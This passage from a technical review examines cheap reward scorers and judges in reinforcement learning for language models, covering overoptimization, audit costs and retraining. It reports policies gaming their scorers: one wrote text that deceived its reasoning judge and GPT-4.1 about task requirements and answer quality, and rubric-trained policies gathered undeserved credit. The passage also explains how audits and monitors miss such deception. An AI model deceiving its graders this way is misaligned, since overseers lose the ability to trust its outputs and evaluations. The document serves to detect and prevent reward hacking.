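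The longer answers also slowed training because the policy had more text to generate. The run with the larger reward model took 10 hours longer than the other 3-billion-parameter runs. A scorer's effect on answer length can therefore matter more for total training time than the scorer's own compute.

PrefBERT needs a reference answer for every prompt, while a reasoning judge usually doesn't. Li and colleagues lacked the compute for a larger evaluator, so they didn't train a policy with a reasoning judge. Their results show that a very small scorer can give a useful reward, but not how close it comes to the judge it would replace.

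### When the policy's answers change

A distilled scorer is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other model families to their test set, the 1.7-billion-parameter probe's agreement with GPT-4o fell from 0.835 to 0.741. A new subject had a smaller effect. A probe trained on science questions scored 0.718 on medical questions, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medicine.

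The policy's own answers also change during training, so the random checks and retraining described for routing are useful here too.

In the probe study, labeling 500 fresh answers every 200 steps would have brought the total labeling cost to about $10, still far below the estimated $124 for judging every rollout with GPT-4o. GRPO compares answers only within a group, so replacing the scorer partway through needn't disrupt training as long as a single version scores each group.

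## What cheaper judging does to overoptimization

Two scorers can agree equally well with a trusted judge on a fixed set of answers and still produce very different policies when used for training. Training moves the policy towards answers that its scorer overrates, and a fixed test set contains few of those. To measure the effect, researchers train several scorers on a trusted judge's labels, train a policy with each scorer, and grade the policies with the trusted judge.

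### Smaller proxies and fewer labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran this experiment with scalar reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Besides the effect of proxy size described earlier, they found that too few labels did similar damage. With fewer than about 2,000 labeled comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat guessing. Above that, more comparisons raised gold rewards and reduced overoptimization. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training a proxy four times on the same ones didn't. The threshold probably depends on the underlying model, since the 1.7-billion-parameter probe needed only 500 labeled answers.

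They also worked out what random error would do by itself. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then

expected gain in gold reward = gain in proxy reward × V / (V + W)

where V is the variance of the gold reward between answers and W is the variance of the noise. If W is half of V, each extra point of proxy reward brings two thirds of a point of gold reward. Noise of this kind wastes part of the training but never makes the gold reward fall. The gold reward did fall in their runs, so the proxies must have had either a different kind of noise or errors that the policy could exploit.

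*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that this work produced no explicit law for the amount of training data, so a developer can't calculate in advance how many labels would keep a distilled scorer safe for a run of a given length. The experiment also did not establish whether a reasoning judge would fail in the same way.

### Judges that reason and judges that don't

Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with language model judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers written by various other models, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these examples to train smaller judges built on Qwen3 models.

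The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned only to predict the gold judge's score. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce both the gold judge's written reasoning and its score, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. This second stage mainly improved formatting, cutting the rate of malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%.

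Each judge then trained policies starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge graded the policies on 1,000 new prompts at various points in training.

Every non-reasoning judge led to overoptimization. Most of the policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and generally allowed a higher peak, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found with larger proxies. Liu, Yu and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting version when training with the 14-billion-parameter judge, but it exploited the judge at all four penalty strengths.

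When policies were trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, their scores from the gold judge kept rising throughout training, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By this measure, a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned was better than a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't. However, policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, peaked higher than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart but still got worse afterward.

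Shorter reasoning gave less protection against overoptimization. With the 8-billion-parameter judge at low effort, policies quickly earned high scores from that judge but low scores from the gold judge. Medium effort produced stronger policies, particularly from Qwen2.5, but on average they didn't match those trained at high effort. At the token prices in the earlier example, moving from high to low effort would save about $3,800 over a run, but in this experiment low effort brought back much of the overoptimization.

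### Agreement did not predict the outcome

Liu, Yu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 held-out examples. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies, as graded by the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
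| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on scores only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, the same, low effort | 79.9 | Severe overoptimization |
| 8 billion, the same, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, below high |
| 8 billion, the same, high effort | 89.3 | Kept rising |

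Three of the rows come from two attempts to get the same result without copying the gold judge's reasoning. In the first, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, so the judges had to find their own way to the gold judge's scores. The 4-billion-parameter judge lost less than a point of agreement, but the policies exploited it much as they had exploited the non-reasoning judges. The second was the rubric experiment described earlier. With the rubrics, the non-reasoning judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the policy still exploited it.

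The answers in the 738 examples came from ordinary models that hadn't been trained to score well with these judges. Many scoring methods can get such answers right and still differ on the strange ones that appear late in training. A judge that has learned the gold judge's reasoning is more likely to score unfamiliar answers as the gold judge would. This is probably why the reasoning mattered so much more than expected from the agreement figures, although the experiment doesn't test this directly.

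Gao, Schulman and Hilton found weak evidence that two proxies with equal error on held-out data would be equally robust. Their proxies all had the same architecture and differed only in size and training data, so the pattern may hold within one type of scorer but not across types. Copying a judge's reasoning can therefore make a distilled scorer harder to exploit, even when copying only the scores gives almost the same agreement.

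### High scores from misleading answers

Liu, Yu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers and found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge. The Llama policy wrote text that misled the judge about the task's requirements and the answer's quality, instead of doing the task. It did this consistently in more than 100 answers that they checked by hand.

The gold judge's instructions already warned it about answers written to win a high score. Liu, Yu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still did not detect it.

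The same answers also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with a baseline model's on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6, between two far stronger models, OpenAI's o3 (92.4) and DeepSeek-R1 (89.2). It scored only 39.1 on the benchmark's hard prompts. The policies that started from the two Qwen models didn't reach the Llama policy's level on the benchmark.

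The policy trained on pairwise comparisons also started from Llama. It deceived GPT-4.1 on both parts, scoring 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts. The experiment's most compute-intensive form of judging therefore produced its most widely effective deception. But the pairwise judge also had 8 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, so comparing in pairs may not be the only cause.

A simple way to describe the difference between the two kinds of judge is to split the training judge's score into three parts:

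training judge's score = true quality + errors it shares with the gold judge + errors of its own

With a non-reasoning judge, the policy mostly exploited the judge's own errors, so the gold score fell. A judge that learned the gold judge's reasoning avoided many of those errors but kept the ones it shared with the gold judge. The policy exploited those instead, so both scores rose. Using more compute for judging had changed the failure and made it harder to notice, because a developer watching the gold score would have seen only improvement.

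Some of the improvement may have been real, but the published scores can't show how much. The example Liu, Yu and colleagues analyse in detail comes from step 1,100, after the rapid rise had begun, and the slower gains before that rise could reflect better answers.

### Why the probe study turned out better

The 1.7-billion-parameter probe described earlier doesn't reason, yet a human annotator clearly preferred the answers of a policy trained with it to those of the untrained policy. This seems hard to reconcile with the failure of every non-reasoning judge in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment.

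One possible reason is that the probe run was much shorter. Xie and colleagues trained on 25,600 answers and updated the policy 800 times. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained on batches of 1,024 for up to 1,200 steps, with four updates per batch. That amounts to at least 1.2 million answers, or 48 times as many, which gave their policies many more chances to find and reinforce ways to exploit the scorer. But a short run isn't necessarily safe, since the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter probe seems to have exploited its scorer within the same 800 updates.

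Scoring each criterion separately might also have helped, because a policy can't earn credit for a specific fact with a generally impressive answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested a similar reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, training a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with a judge that gave a separate verdict on every criterion. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used gpt-oss-120b, which is stronger but much more expensive to run.

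Mahmoud and colleagues then checked the policies with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the policy's newly earned credit on the criteria that all three models rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel | New credit rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
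| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving to the end. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to medical questions, undeserved credit grew about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the one with 7 billion.

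Per-criterion scoring therefore can't explain the probe's success by itself, and neither can overall agreement. On its test set, the probe agreed with GPT-4o on about 84% of criteria, close to GPT-4o-mini's 83% agreement with the panel on medical questions. But the probe wrongly passed 6.7% of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science. A policy can raise its reward by collecting wrong passes, but not wrong fails, which withhold credit. A stricter scorer may therefore be harder to exploit at the same overall accuracy, although these figures come from different questions and different reference judges.

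Both judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment tended to make the same kinds of mistake, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In about a third of these mistakes, the judge passed an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Splitting such criteria before training should help, but it would require more verdicts per answer, and the researchers didn't test it.

Third, the probe may look more successful than it was, because GPT-4o both labeled the probe's training data and graded the final policies. The gold judge in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study also did both, which completely hid the deception. The human comparison makes such a failure unlikely in the probe study, but the annotator saw the reference answer and the titles of the rubric's criteria, so the comparison was not independent of the rubric.

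In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, a panel of three models judging with the rubrics preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, so the policy learned to write long answers with more claims, including more false ones. A stronger judge can't correct this because it applies the same incomplete rubric.

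The starting policies may matter as well. Xie and colleagues started from a base model not trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o scored it only 0.232 out of 1, so it had plenty of room to improve by answering the questions properly. The other two experiments started from models that already followed instructions well, so real improvements were harder to find and tricks were relatively more rewarding.

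The short run and the weak starting policy seem the most likely explanations, but nobody has tested them with a longer run or a stronger starting model. Until someone does, the probe study is good evidence for using a low-compute scorer in short runs, but it provides little evidence about long ones.

### What a 2% audit costs

The random checks described for routing also work as an audit of a cheap scorer: a stronger, different judge grades a small random share of the answers. In the example run, with 1,024 answers per step and 1,000 steps, a 2% audit covers about 20 answers per step and 20,480 in total. Its cost relative to ordinary judging is

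extra cost = audited share × auditor's cost per answer / training judge's cost per answer

The table uses the earlier prices of $1 per million tokens read and $4 per million written. It assumes the auditor reads 1,000 tokens and writes 982 for each answer.

| Training judge | Grading every answer | 2% audit at the same prices | 2% audit at ten times the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | $5,000 | $100 (2% extra) | $1,000 (20% extra) |
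| Low effort | $1,200 | $100 (8% extra) | $1,000 (84% extra) |
| Distilled scorer | Almost nothing | $100 | $1,000 |

With a distilled scorer, the audit accounts for nearly all of the judging cost, but having the more expensive auditor grade every answer would cost about $50,000. If the developer uses the audit only for monitoring, it adds no waiting time because no update depends on its result.

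The most useful quantity to track is the average difference between the two judges' scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar check, in which both judges grade a separate set of test answers every 20 steps. It treats growth in the gap as the sign of reward hacking and ignores the gap's absolute size, since one judge may be consistently stricter than the other.

Ten steps of a 2% audit give about 205 graded answers. If the difference between the judges' scores has a standard deviation of two points on the scale from 0 to 9, the average difference is accurate to within about 0.3 points, so a drift of half a point would show up within ten steps or so. Rare tricks are harder to catch. If one answer in a thousand contains a trick, ten steps of audits have only a 19% chance of including at least one example. Once the trick has spread to a tenth of all answers, the same audits would include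 about 20.

### Choosing what the auditor does

As with routing, random audits are better at detecting hacks than at discouraging them. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested using audits to correct the reward during GRPO training. In its main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs, and a strong verifier checked some of the answers that a weak verifier had passed. Training started from a checkpoint where about a quarter of the answers were already hacks.

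| How the system chose answers to audit | Late share of hacks, range over three runs |
|---|---|
| Single answers at random | 46% to 56% |
| Whole groups in random order | 36% to 52% |
| Targeted groups | Near zero |

The targeted method, which looks for hacks where they earn reward, brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps. It also needed only about half as many labels as random selection, because its labeling budget was a fraction of the answers that passed the weak verifier, and that budget shrank as hacking disappeared. A developer could use random audits to measure hacking and targeted audits to correct it. The result may not carry over fully to open-ended writing, where no verifier is as reliable as a good set of program tests.

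Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a large training run for agents. Outside the training loop, Xiaomi regularly checked trajectories for hacking and used what it found to repair the training environments. Within the loop, a grader set the reward of each confirmed hack to zero before the system calculated the group's advantages. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout, but this figure excludes any deception that Xiaomi's graders missed.

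The auditor should come from a different model family. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel used models from three families. If each of the three models grades a whole rubric in one call, checking 300 answers every 25 steps takes 900 calls, an average of 36 per step, which is nearly twice as many as the 2% audit. Even then, the audit could fail, since the policy in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment deceived both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

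Changing the auditor's question can help as much as changing its model. The panel reached opposite verdicts with and without rubrics, which suggests that an auditor should also compare new answers with the starting policy's answers, without seeing the rubric. People should read some of the answers too. The Llama policy deceived so consistently that reading ten answers would probably have exposed it, and reading 20 answers every 100 steps adds up to only 200 over the whole run.

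Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, sample ten answers to each of 300 questions, and calculate how likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric:

gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)]

The gap, averaged per token, is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training judge's own reward was still at or near its highest at the end of every run, so it could not be used to detect the decline.

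Measuring the gap every 25 steps would add about 12% to the sampling in the example run, plus the compute to calculate the probabilities. The gap can indicate when to stop, but not which answers are bad. It also might not reveal a flaw in the rubric, since the gap and the panel's reward depend on the same criteria.

Another option is to look for signs of exploitation inside the reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to find answers that a frozen reward model overrates and another to recognise such answers from the reward model's internal representations. The detector also helped in domains other than the one it was trained on. Because the reward model already computes these representations for every answer, such a detector might be able to check every rollout with little extra compute.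 It could serve as a first filter for an auditor that uses more compute.

### Retraining the scorer on recent answers

The audit also produces fresh labels. A 2% audit labels 20 answers per step, which adds up to 500 about every 25 steps, as many as Xie and colleagues used to fit their probe for reinforcement learning. Refitting a probe takes minutes, so a developer could do it many times in a run. Retraining a reasoning judge takes far more compute, and a comparison of frozen scorers doesn't show this advantage of the probe.

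Several experiments suggest that updating the reward during training helps limit overoptimization. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained on mathematics with a frozen reward model collapsed around step 120. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%, while its reward jumped to nearly the maximum. When the reward model was updated alongside the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

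*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) found a larger difference with a different kind of scorer, one that learns to tell the policy's answers from human ones. In one setting, a 3-billion-parameter policy scored 85.8% against an instruction-tuned model when the scorer was refitted throughout training, and 58.1% when the scorer stayed frozen. With the frozen scorer, the policy exploited answer length, which distinguished its early samples from human writing but became unreliable as the policy changed. Neither experiment used a scorer distilled from a reasoning judge, so the size of the benefit could be quite different for that kind of scorer.

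Retraining the scorer doesn't always require new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old training answers that the current policy is likely to write. Retraining this way after every few policy updates significantly improved results on summarization and chat. But reweighting can't teach the scorer to penalize a trick that appears in none of the original answers.

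*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead adapts the reward model to the policy's hidden states during training. In one example, a frozen reward model had learned to favor apologies, and the policy apologized more and more until training collapsed. The method avoids a separate round of labeling, but the reward then depends on the policy's internal states, which creates the risk described earlier for distilled scorers.

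None of these experiments compares a low-compute, regularly updated scorer plus audits with a reasoning judge on every answer at equal total compute. Retraining corrects only the mistakes the auditor detects. If gpt-oss-120b had supplied the fresh labels in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, it would have marked the deceptive answers as excellent, and each new version of the scorer would have learned to reward them. To prevent this, people would have to read the answers, find the deceptive ones and add them to the training data with low scores.
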